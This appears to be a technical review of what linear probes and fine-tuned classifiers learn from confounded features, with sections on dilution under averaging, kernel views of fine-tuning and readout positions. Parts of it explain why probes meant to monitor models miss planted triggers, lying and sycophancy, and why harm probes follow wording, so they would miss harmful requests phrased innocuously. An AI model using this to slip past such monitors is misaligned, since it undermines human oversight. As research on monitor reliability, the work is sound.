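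Neither extreme is plainly better. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the covariance-adjusted probe with the difference of means, using 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The covariance-adjusted probe's AUC was only 0.002 higher on 54 easy cases but 0.117 higher on 22 hard ones, so the difference of means had missed information in the hard cases that a linear probe could recover.

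*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found that mean differences were mostly more reproducible than logistic probe weights. For averaged activations of English text in one model, directions from different halves of the topics had an agreement of 0.72 for mean differences and 0.18 for probe weights. For Hausa, the figures were 0.40 and 0.25, which were too uncertain to tell apart. Weakening a probe's regularization penalty may therefore help a researcher find features that the mean difference misses, but the probe may also depend more on which passages were sampled.

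### How averaging dilutes a local feature

The length of *a* depends on how many tokens a feature affects as well as on how strongly it affects each one. Suppose a planted marker shifts the activations of 5 tokens by 12 units each in a passage of 150 tokens. The average moves by

5 × 12 / 150 = 0.4

A style that shifts every token by 1 unit moves the average by 1. The marker shifts each token it touches by 12 units, but it touches so few tokens that it moves the average by only 0.4. Strength is proportional to the square of the shift in the average, so the style is about six times as strong as the marker (1 against 0.16), and the probe follows the style.

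Whether the marker or the style moves the average more depends on the length of the passage. At 60 tokens they move it equally, and in shorter passages the marker moves it more. A probe trained on short messages could therefore stop responding to a marker it followed in training when it is applied to long documents.

Averaging partly cancels random variation between tokens, but not by enough to offset the loss of signal from a local feature. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) analyzes a signal in *R* of *L* tokens, with independent noise in every token. Averaging multiplies the signal by *R/L* and the noise by 1/√*L*. If the passage becomes four times as long but the marker stays the same length, the signal falls to a quarter and the noise to a half. A feature present at every token keeps its full signal while the noise falls, so longer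 passages make it easier to detect.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports both effects in systems that turn activations into verbal descriptions. When the input was an average over a window of tokens, the descriptions mentioned a fabricated claim more often as the window grew, until it was wider than the fabricated passage, and then steadily less often. These systems are far more complicated than linear probes, but averaging causes the dilution before any classifier receives the result. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) gives a similar example from a small model that represents sentences by averages, where a component associated with numerical tokens had limited influence on the average.

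The figure of 0.4 assumes that the marker changes only its own tokens, but activations depend on earlier tokens, so the marker can also affect every token after it. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes the same point about text embeddings, whose token vectors already contain context from other sentences before they are averaged. If 100 later tokens each moved by 1 unit in the marker's direction, the total shift would be (60 + 100)/150, or about 1.07, slightly more than the shift from the style. The earlier a marker appears in a passage, the more tokens it can affect. The share of tokens that a feature occupies is therefore only a rough guide to its shift, and it is better to measure the shift directly.

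### Activation differences and measured strengths

The grid study made that measurement for each of its 37 features. The researchers subtracted the mean activation of passages with one value of the feature from the mean of passages with the other. They balanced the partner feature so that it cancelled. When the feature was language, for example, both means were taken over equal shares of code and prose. They then compared the size of the difference with the feature's strength.

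The two matched well for the mean-pooled probe, even on features that one might have expected to be exceptions, such as the planted random string, all capitals and leetspeak. They were much less closely related for fine-tuned classifiers.

If the probe's weights were exactly the difference of class means, one could calculate every margin from the four cell averages without training anything. The match therefore mainly confirms that the assumptions hold well enough for these passages and this strongly regularised probe. One assumption, which the algebra does not guarantee, is that a feature shifts the average by a similar amount whichever feature accompanies it. The relation is also slightly curved, as expected if strength grows with the square of the shift.

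The match may also explain why the probe rankings were nearly identical in five different models. If the size of the shift determines strength, features that shift the average a lot in one model must also do so in the others. That seems plausible for leetspeak or Spanish, which change almost every token.

Dilution probably helps explain why lying affects the probe's output so weakly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the output barely changed even when the researchers made every sentence of a passage false. Lying must also shift each token's activation very little, or shift it in directions that vary from one lie to the next and so cancel out in the average.

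### The winner depends on the layer

The shifts *a* and *b* can change in length from layer to layer. The researchers repeated the probe contests at each layer and found that most features kept their rank, with a few large exceptions:

| Feature | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Fairly strong | Much weaker | Among the strongest |
| Argumentative structure | Weak | Near the top | Weak |
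| Lying, sycophancy, AI self-reference | Among the weakest | Among the weakest | Among the weakest |

Code lost ground between the early and late layers. Harmfulness and refusal stayed near the bottom overall but moved around more in the middle.

The researchers interpret the pattern for language and argument as a sign that the middle layers work with more abstract features. This fits with early activations still being close to the words of the passage and late ones having to favour a next token in the right language. But the shifts would be the same size if the middle layers represented language just as clearly in a smaller part of the activation, so the ranking doesn't show that information about language disappears there.

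The claim that "the probe follows language" therefore needs to specify a layer. People often choose the layer at which a probe is most accurate, but when features are perfectly confounded, probes at several layers may classify all the training and validation passages correctly while following different features. Accuracy can guide the choice of layer only if the validation data include conflict cells.

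### Probes for harmful requests

The researchers in the grid study planted every confound on purpose, but confounds can also arise unplanned, as they did with probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activation at the last token to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes scored above 98 per cent on prompts from the same sources as the training data. But simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent, so wording alone was enough to predict most of the labels.

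The researchers then asked GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. These prompts belong in a conflict cell of the grid because they combine the phrasing of a malicious prompt with harmless content. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of them correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. This rise rules out the possibility that the probes flag everything unfamiliar, and it suggests that they had learned to detect phrasing.

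One remedy is to train on data in which the wording does not reveal the label. XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, is designed to do this by using the same alarming words in both classes. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Each prompt is labelled by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it. Tsatsos trained logistic probes on XSTest for four base models, using standardised activations averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

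To find out how much the probes gained from the activations, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone. The best of these used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on types of XSTest prompt left out of its training data. Classifiers based on whole words reached 0.68, and prompt length reached 0.51, hardly better than chance. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93.

The next test used prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by different authors. Tsatsos compared 655 toxic prompts with 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, added 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, and recorded how often each probe flagged each kind of prompt at its default threshold.

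| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

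On XSTest the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench the advantage ranged from 0.20 for the largest model down to 0.03 for Llama, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. The probes' measured performance depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. They flagged about a third of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, but separated toxic prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.94 or more. A developer who tested them only against ordinary instructions would miss those false positives and think the probes nearly perfect.

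Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. This is a reasonable reading, but a grid experiment would provide stronger evidence. OR-Bench differs from XSTest in more than one way, and a probe can lose accuracy on unfamiliar text without having learned any particular shortcut. The threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which suggests that scores also shifted between the two sets for other reasons. Some of the supposedly safe prompts may also be harmful, since their labels come from the benchmark's own moderation.

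The squared-length rule is only a rough guide to these probes because they used standardised activations and an ordinary penalty. OR-Bench supplies prompts that sound harmful, some of them toxic and some safe, and the ordinary instructions neither sound harmful nor are harmful. The grid still lacks harmful requests in innocuous wording. A probe that follows the appearance of harm would miss those requests, which is probably a more serious error for a monitor than a false alarm.

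## What a fine-tuned classifier follows

How far a feature shifts the averaged activations largely predicts what a mean-pooled probe will follow, but it predicts much less well what a fine-tuned classifier will follow. In the grid study, the two methods' rankings of the 37 features had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63. For the margins of individual pairs, the Pearson correlation (how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) was 0.52.

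The figure for pairs is probably lower because each margin contains some variation that the feature strengths don't explain, not because the two methods disagree further. This unexplained variation weakens any correlation between margins. If the strengths account for 74 per cent of the variation for fine-tuning and 85 per cent for probing, and the rest is unrelated between the two, a correlation of 0.63 between strengths would become 0.63 × √(0.74 × 0.85) ≈ 0.50 between margins.

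### Where the rankings diverge

The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.87 on the first 21 features the researchers tried, but only 0.63 on the full set of 37. The researchers attribute the drop to the planted triggers and safety-related features added later. Fine-tuned classifiers followed many of the triggers far more readily than the size of the triggers' activation shifts would suggest. The measured agreement therefore depends heavily on which features are included, and without triggers and safety-related content, the two methods might have seemed nearly interchangeable.

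Suppose the harmful passages in a training set all end with "This concludes the passage." because they came from the same source. A fine-tuned classifier might learn to detect little besides that sentence, while a mean-pooled probe might hardly respond to it.

The researchers could not establish why the methods differ. They suspect that fine-tuning uses *attention*, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, to pick up cues that occupy only a small part of the passage. A standard approximation from neural network theory makes this idea more precise.

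### Fine-tuning as a linear classifier on gradients

Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the log-odds of X over Y that a model with weights θ computes for passage *x*. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

*f*(*x*; θ + Δθ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ)·Δθ

The gradient ∇*f* lists, for each weight, how much the log-odds would change if that weight increased slightly. The original model determines this list for every passage before training. Fine-tuning only sets Δθ, which multiplies the list just as a probe's weights multiply an activation. For small changes, fine-tuning therefore amounts to training a linear classifier on gradients, with about 1.7 billion inputs for Qwen3-1.7B.

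One training step on a passage *x′* changes the log-odds of another passage *x* in proportion to

*K*(*x*, *x′*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x′*)

The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar the model's gradients are on two passages. If they are similar, training the model to answer X on one passage also pushes it towards X on the other.

The gradient has a part for each layer, and the output layer's part is the simplest. The model computes the log-odds as (*u*_X − *u*_Y)·*h*, where *h* is the final activation at the decision token and *u*_X and *u*_Y are the output weights for the two letters. The derivative with respect to *u*_X is *h*, so this part of fine-tuning works like a probe on the decision token. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) splits the kernel in the same way. One component depends only on the final activations,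 and the other depends on how those activations would change if the inner layers changed. Training a probe on the final activations involves only the first component, while fine-tuning involves both.

An inner layer multiplies the vector *a*ₜ at each token *t* by some weight matrix *W*. Because the layer uses the same *W* at every token, the gradient adds up a contribution from each:

∇_W *f* = Σₜ *g*ₜ *a*ₜᵀ

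Here *g*ₜ is the token's influence, or how much the log-odds would change if the matrix's output at that token changed. If nothing at a token can affect the answer, its *g*ₜ is zero and it drops out of the sum. For two passages with *T* and *T′* tokens, the similarities on which the two methods rely are

- inner layer: Σₜ Σₛ (*g*ₜ·*g′*ₛ)(*a*ₜ·*a′*ₛ)
- mean-pooled probe: (1/*TT′*) Σₜ Σₛ (*a*ₜ·*a′*ₛ)

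Both compare every token of one passage with every token of the other. The mean-pooled probe gives all these comparisons equal weight, whereas fine-tuning weights them by influence on the answer. (The sum for fine-tuning also includes the tokens of the question after the passage.)

| Classifier | What it reads | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | Activations of the passage | One over the passage length |
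| Decision-token probe | Activation at the decision token | All on the decision token |
| Fine-tuning, output layer | Final activation at the decision token | All on the decision token |
| Fine-tuning, inner layers | Activations throughout the prompt | Influence on the answer |

### How a short trigger can beat a diffuse style

In the earlier dilution example, the probe followed a style that shifts every token by 1 unit rather than a marker that shifts 5 of 150 tokens by 12 units each. Influence can be treated as a single positive number per token, with the numbers adding up to 1. If the five marker tokens have half of the total influence, the marker's weighted shift is 0.5 × 12 = 6, while the style's is still 1. Strength is proportional to the square of the shift, so the marker is now 36 times as strong as the style.

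The marker needs far less influence than that to outweigh the competing signal. The two are equal when the marker's tokens have one twelfth of the total influence, which is 2.5 times their share under equal weighting. A model could plausibly give a few unusual tokens that much influence.

Training can also increase the attention that the trigger receives. An attention head computes a weighted average *o* = Σₜ αₜ*v*ₜ of vectors from earlier tokens. It gets the weights αₜ by scoring each token and converting the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *g* is the influence of the head's output on the log-odds, the derivative with respect to a token's score is

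αₜ *g*·(*v*ₜ − *o*)

The derivative is large for a token that already receives some attention and whose vector differs from the average in a way that affects the answer. When training raises the token's attention weight αₜ, the derivative initially grows too, so a small preference for the trigger can reinforce itself. This can't happen in a mean-pooled probe because its token weights are fixed. The linear approximation doesn't capture this growth because it keeps the gradients at their original values.

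Early in training, the algebra for the mean-pooled probe also applies to fine-tuning, with gradient shifts replacing activation shifts. This would explain why each feature also has roughly one strength under fine-tuning, but the features rank differently. It also fits the researchers' finding that fine-tuning agrees better with the decision-token probe than with the mean-pooled one.

The grid study did not test this explanation. One test would be to compute the gradient of the log-odds for each passage, average the gradients within each cell and check whether the resulting shifts predict the fine-tuning strengths. Another would be to lengthen the passages while keeping the trigger the same. If the explanation is right, the trigger should lose strength much faster for the mean-pooled probe than for fine-tuning.

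### How good the linear approximation is

The account above is exact only for very small weight changes. The main test of whether real fine-tuning comes close is Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They define *kernel behavior* by two properties:

- **Linearization.** At each step, the change in the model's output is close to the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights.
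- **Fixed features.** The gradient for any given input stays close to what it was before training.

The researchers trained a classifier on the gradients of RoBERTa-base before fine-tuning and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base is a masked language model, which fills in blanks, whereas Qwen predicts the next token. For film reviews, for instance, the researchers appended a phrase such as "It was ___" and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data.

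On 12 of the 14 tasks, the gradient classifier consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. With 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3 per cent on film reviews, compared with 89.0 for fine-tuning. On classifying questions by type, it scored only 56.0 per cent, compared with 80.3 for fine-tuning.

A good score doesn't prove that fine-tuning worked the same way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the two properties directly and found both in 8 of the 14 tasks. Their criteria were lenient, since a task passed the linearization test if the approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Even for the tasks that passed, up to half of the improvement could therefore have come from changes that the approximation leaves out.

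The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On tasks where the two methods were within 3 points of each other with a prompt, the gap without one was up to 16 points. The researchers' theory explains this by guaranteeing kernel behavior only for tasks that a sufficiently wide pretrained model could already solve from the prompt alone. Such a model needs only a slight adjustment. For the question-type task, the prompt was a single colon, which didn't indicate what the task was.

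The grid study's prompt has much the same problem, because it offers categories X and Y without explaining either. No pretrained model, however wide, could reliably answer correctly before training, so the guarantee doesn't apply and fine-tuning may well have gone beyond the linear regime. The learning rate also matters. On a news-topic task, the gradient classifier did well but fine-tuning did not show kernel behavior, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best-performing run used too large a learning rate.

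More recent work has tried to keep fine-tuning within that regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Their main experiments used RoBERTa with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices and freezes everything else. The results for sentiment classification were as follows:

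| Penalty | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between the model and its linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to its linear approximation. The strongest penalties did this, but on this task mild ones widened the gap, even though the weights moved less. Small weight changes alone therefore don't show that the linear account holds. Accuracy hardly changed except at the strongest penalty, so a researcher could repeat the grid experiment with a fairly strong one without losing much accuracy. If the fine-tuned classifiers then followed different features than they did without the penalty, that would suggest that larger weight changes affect which features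 a classifier follows.

There is less evidence about decoder models, the type that predicts the next token and includes Qwen. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if a network containing transformer decoders is wide enough. This is encouraging for the kernel account, but it doesn't establish whether a model with 1.7 billion weights is wide enough. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report results for two older decoder models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. Neither work examines which of two confounded features a decoder follows.

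### When fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Larger weight changes also alter the activations. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how this can make a fine-tuned model classify unfamiliar inputs differently from a probe, even when both fit the training data.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can distort a useful pretrained feature. Suppose the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and a pretrained layer already computes *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. In the training data, *x*₂ is always zero. A probe on *z* learns to multiply it by 2, which gives the correct output for every input, including those where *x*₂ is not zero. Fine-tuning trains the multiplier and the layer's two weights together. Because *x*₂ is always zero in training, its weight gets no gradient and stays at 1. If the multiplier starts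 at zero and the steps are very small, the weight on *x*₁ rises to about 1.60 and the multiplier to about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but its overall coefficient on *x*₂ is about 1.25 instead of 2.

Fine-tuning changes the representation in directions that the training data cover and leaves it unchanged in the others. The researchers call this *feature distortion*. They tested the idea on image classifiers, using ten data sets that differ from the training data, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches.

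| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted data sets. The two exceptions were close imitations of the original data. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning from it did best on average, because the output layer then needs little adjustment and the layers below change less.

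The measured distortion differed less between familiar and unfamiliar images than the theory predicts. In one experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. In real data, the two kinds of image share many directions, so changing the features of one also changes those of the other.

Conflict cells, such as Spanish prose, are also a kind of shifted data. A classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose never sees language vary independently of code, so the training loss has little direct effect on how the model represents that variation. Fine-tuning can still change it as a side effect. This helps explain why a fine-tuned classifier and a probe could agree on all the training passages but differ on Spanish prose, though not which feature either will follow. Kumar and colleagues could call the probe better because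 their test images had correct labels. When the two features are perfectly confounded in training, the training set gives no reason to call either one correct.

Their experiments also used a randomly initialised output layer. The grid study did not need one because Qwen already has output weights for the letters X and Y. But those weights have no obvious connection to Spanish or code, so they may be no better than random ones as a starting point.

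Tomihari and Sato later extended the analysis to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found that the size of the output weights matters as well as their direction. During the first steps of fine-tuning, the change in the activations is proportional to the size of the output weights, but the inner layers' effect on the log-odds is proportional to the square of that size. With large output weights, a small change in the activations is therefore enough to change the answer. Training a probe first makes the output weights larger, which is another reason it protects the pretrained features.

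Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, argue that kernel analyses cannot describe how fine-tuning learns a feature the model lacks, because they treat fine-tuning as a linear adjustment around the pretrained weights. They studied a small network that already has all but one of the features a task requires. When its output layer trains much faster than its hidden layer, the network learns the missing feature and keeps the others intact. Training a probe before fine-tuning worked less well, because the probe's weights compensate for the missing feature and give fine-tuning a poor starting point.

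This result depends on random Gaussian inputs and features at right angles to one another, so it provides little direct evidence about language models. But it does suggest that if the original activations barely represent a feature such as lying, fine-tuning might build a better representation of it, which a probe cannot do.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

A feature's strength can depend on which values occurred together in training. The effect was usually small, but the grid study found some clear exceptions. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to detect mood, while one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned to detect confidence.

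Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the classifier followed when sycophancy was paired with hedging or parenthetical asides, and when argumentative structure was paired with a planted string. This happened almost only with fine-tuning. The two features in such a pair usually shifted the model's activations in similar directions, but some other pairs that did the same showed no large difference. The researchers found no conclusive rule for predicting these exceptions.

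Hedging may affect a happy passage differently from a sad one, but this interaction between the features cancels out of the average margin in the algebra for the simplest linear probe. The same is true with gradients in place of activations. Let *D*₁ be the mean gradient for confident, happy passages minus the mean for hedged, sad ones, and let *D*₂ be the mean for confident, sad passages minus the mean for hedged, happy ones. Early in fine-tuning by ordinary gradient descent, the margin of confidence over mood is proportional to *D*₁·*D*₂ whichever way the correlation runs.

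Something else must therefore produce the exceptions. One candidate is the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. As Malladi and colleagues explain, early Adam steps with a small learning rate move every weight by about the same amount and use only the *sign* of its gradient. The margins then become proportional to sign(*D*₁)·*D*₂ and sign(*D*₂)·*D*₁, which need not be equal. Suppose a model had only two weights, with *D*₁ = (4, −1) and *D*₂ = (2, 3):

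| Training classes | Ordinary gradient descent | Sign of the gradient only |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and happy, hedged and sad | 8 − 3 = 5, confidence wins | 2 − 3 = −1, mood wins |
| Confident and sad, hedged and happy | 8 − 3 = 5, confidence wins | 4 − 1 = 3, confidence wins |

With invented numbers, this reproduces the observed pattern without requiring interacting features or large weight changes. It would also explain why probes are largely unaffected, since a regularised logistic probe has a single best solution, which a suitable optimiser will find whatever path it takes. Repeating the affected contests with ordinary gradient descent would test this directly.

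Larger weight changes could also explain the exceptions. If two features shift the gradients in similar directions, the training classes are farther apart on one diagonal than on the other, by a factor of about 1.6 in the earlier parallelogram. To become equally confident on the closer pair, a linear classifier needs weights about 1.6 times as large. Fine-tuning would therefore have to move further from the pretrained model, where the linear approximation is less reliable. This would fit the finding that the exceptions mostly involve correlated features. It would also be consistent with some correlated pairs behaving normally, because moving further makes a departure from the linear regime more likely but not certain.

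Interaction between features could still contribute indirectly once fine-tuning leaves the linear regime. When the features are closely matched, chance is a simpler possible explanation, because retraining on the same data sometimes changes which one the classifier follows. A researcher would have to find the same reversal across several training runs to establish that the correlation is responsible.

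### Failed runs on closely matched features

About 40 per cent of the runs on closely matched features produced constant-label models. These runs look more like failures of training than a compromise between two equally strong features, because the models put high probability on the same label for every passage. Suppose such a model favours X by 5 nats on every passage. Its loss is almost zero on the half of the training data labelled X and about 5 nats on the other half, for an average of about 2.5. A model that ignored the passage and gave both letters even odds would have a loss of only 0.69 nats.

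The linear account does not explain such failures. Either feature alone separates the training classes, and sufficiently small steps would keep reducing a linear classifier's loss. The failures suggest that the steps were too large, and a lower learning rate might prevent many of them.

It is less clear why failed runs should be common among closely matched pairs. Two features can be closely matched because both are strong or because both are weak. Spanish and leetspeak together would make the training classes easy to tell apart, while lying and sycophancy would leave the model with very little to learn from. If weakness is the cause, the failures should be concentrated in pairs of weak features. Part of the association may also arise because failed runs pull the margin towards zero, so a pair on which training often fails will look closely matched even if one feature is stronger.

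These failures and the variation between runs limit what one can conclude from a single fine-tuned classifier. If the classifier follows code rather than language by a small margin, one from another run on the same data might follow language, or neither. Repeated runs would show whether the preference is consistent.

### Other ways of training the model

The preference for stronger features also appears when a model is trained on behavior instead of labels. Besides teaching the model cheerful or gloomy behavior, the researchers trained it to refuse requests, express caution or disclose information on one class of passages but not the other. On the agreement scale from −1 to +1, refusal scored +0.83, caution +0.60 and disclosure +0.56, which correspond to agreement on about 92, 80 and 78 per cent of passages. The label classifier is therefore a good guide to which feature a trained refusal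 will depend on, but a weaker one for caution and disclosure.

The experiments also included a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from examples of preferred and rejected ones. In its training data, the better answers also differed from the worse ones in style. The reward model followed the same ranking as the label classifiers, so a style that determined the classifiers' labels also tended to determine the reward. Developers use such scores to train chatbots, so the training could reinforce that style even where it no longer went with quality.

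Direct preference optimisation gave almost the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, and the linear account suggests why. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, every training step follows the gradient of

log( P(*y*⁺) / P(*y*⁻) )

multiplied by a positive number. If the answers are the letters X and Y, this is the gradient of the same log-odds that a fine-tuned classifier uses. Ordinary fine-tuning follows it too, once the model gives almost all of the probability to the two letters. The methods differ in how much weight they give each passage, but they start from the same gradients. For longer answers, the gradients depend on the whole text, so close agreement is less certain in advance.

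The results for reward models, refusal, caution and disclosure, like those for the other trained behaviors, come from the earlier 21 features.

The researchers also tested *in-context learning*, in which the model infers the rule from labelled examples in the prompt and no weights change. The resulting ranking correlated with the fine-tuning ranking at about 0.63, roughly as high as the probe's. This suggests that part of the preference for certain features is already present in the pretrained model. But the comparison covered only 32 pairs, the margins were about a sixth of the size, and a model as small as Qwen3-1.7B could barely do the task.

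## Reading the average of the passage or the token before the answer

The features a linear probe follows depend partly on which activations it reads. In the grid study, the decision-token probe agreed with fine-tuning much more closely than the mean-pooled probe did, even though neither probe changed the model's weights.

### What each readout contains

The average mostly reflects features that run through the whole passage, because it dilutes those that occupy only a few tokens.

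A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Because the decision token comes after the passage, its activations can carry information about the whole passage. Activations at the first token of a text carry no information about what follows. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear classifiers were 47 to 57 per cent accurate when trained at the first token and 82 to 90 per cent accurate when trained at a token within 30 tokens of the end.

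Every prompt in the grid study ends with the same question, so the decision token is always the same colon and starts from the same vector. Sadeghi and Becker explain that an activation is the sum of that starting vector and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so they can't bring in anything from the passage. Any difference between two passages at the decision token must have come through attention.

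Attention can focus on a short trigger without diluting it, but it can also omit information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that a single activation contains only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier context, so combining activations from many tokens recovers information that no single position retains.

### How well each readout predicts fine-tuning

The algebra for the simplest linear probe works for any activation, so a feature's strength at the decision token should depend on how far the feature shifts the activation there. The grid study measured these shifts and compared them with the fine-tuning strengths of the 37 features. It also trained both kinds of probe on three other models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using 100 pairs of features. The table gives Spearman correlations with the fine-tuning ranking of the original model, Qwen3-1.7B.

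| Readout | Activation shifts in Qwen3-1.7B | Probes on the three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision token | 0.85 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Average of the passage | 0.63 | 0.65–0.71 |

With only 37 features, the usual approximation gives wide 95 per cent intervals for the first column, about 0.73 to 0.92 for the decision token and 0.38 to 0.79 for the average. The results from the other models make it less likely that the gap is peculiar to Qwen3-1.7B's activations. But the researchers compared all the models with the same fine-tuning ranking, so these results are not independent replications.

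The other models' fine-tuning rankings correlated with Qwen3-1.7B's at 0.86 to 0.92. A decision-token probe on a different model predicted what a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B would follow almost as well as fine-tuning that different model did. This fits the kernel account, in which the output layer's part of fine-tuning works like a probe on the decision token.

### Two differences between the probes

The decision-token probe reads a different position from the mean-pooled probe, and it also reads a prompt that contains a question. The higher correlation could come from either difference or from the two together. Separating them takes two more measurements:

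| | No question | With a question |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of the passage** | 0.63 | Not measured |
| **One token at the end** | Not measured | 0.85 |

One missing control is a probe on the last token of the passage, with no question after it. If its ranking matched fine-tuning about as well as the decision token's did, the information that attention collects by the end of any text would be enough to explain that match. If the correlation stayed near 0.63, the question would have to contribute to the decision token's closer match.

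Two of the planted features in this control, a fixed closing sentence and a signature line, come at the end of the passage, so a last-token probe would read the planted text itself. The last token is also often a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averages gave better vectors for a text's language than last tokens, and suggests that punctuation and other positional effects interfere at the end of a sequence. A researcher could reduce both problems by adding the same neutral marker, such as a line break, after every passage, and by checking whether the result holds without the two features at the end.

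The other control averages the activations of passage tokens that come after the question. Each passage token can then draw on the question, so the average could change. A question placed after the passage can't change the passage tokens' activations, so their average would be the same with or without it.

Another experiment in the study suggests that adding a question would change the mean-pooled probe's results little. When the researchers placed an instruction naming one of the features before the passage, those results barely changed. However, they compared this instruction with a neutral prompt of the same form, so the experiment shows the effect of naming a feature, not of having a question. Ranking the features under the neutral prompt would nearly supply the missing control. The last-token control seems more likely to be informative, because there is no comparable evidence about how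 it would turn out.

### Changing the position alone

Sadeghi and Becker compared positions while keeping the text the same, testing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For truthfulness, they gave each model a question followed by a true or false answer. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of positive and negative reviews, with no question. They used the last token's activation, the average over the answer or review, or *max pooling* (the last column), which here means scoring every token in the answer or review separately and keeping the highest score.

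| Concept | Model | AUC at the last token | Change with the average | Change with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

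The average did slightly worse on truthfulness and slightly better on sentiment, though none of the sentiment gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment runs through the whole review. The poor results for the maximum are weaker evidence about max pooling in general, because they calculated the direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, and activations in the middle of a text have a different average and spread than those at the last token.

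In the truthfulness test, the question came before the answer, so the averaged tokens could also carry information about the question. This resembles the missing control in which the passage follows the question. Probes on the average and on the last token differed little in accuracy, but the test did not measure which of two confounded features each probe would rely on.

No way of reading the tokens has been best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, reports that the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the other two. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost*, probes that read a single token did worse than most, while averaging over all tokens was among the strongest methods.

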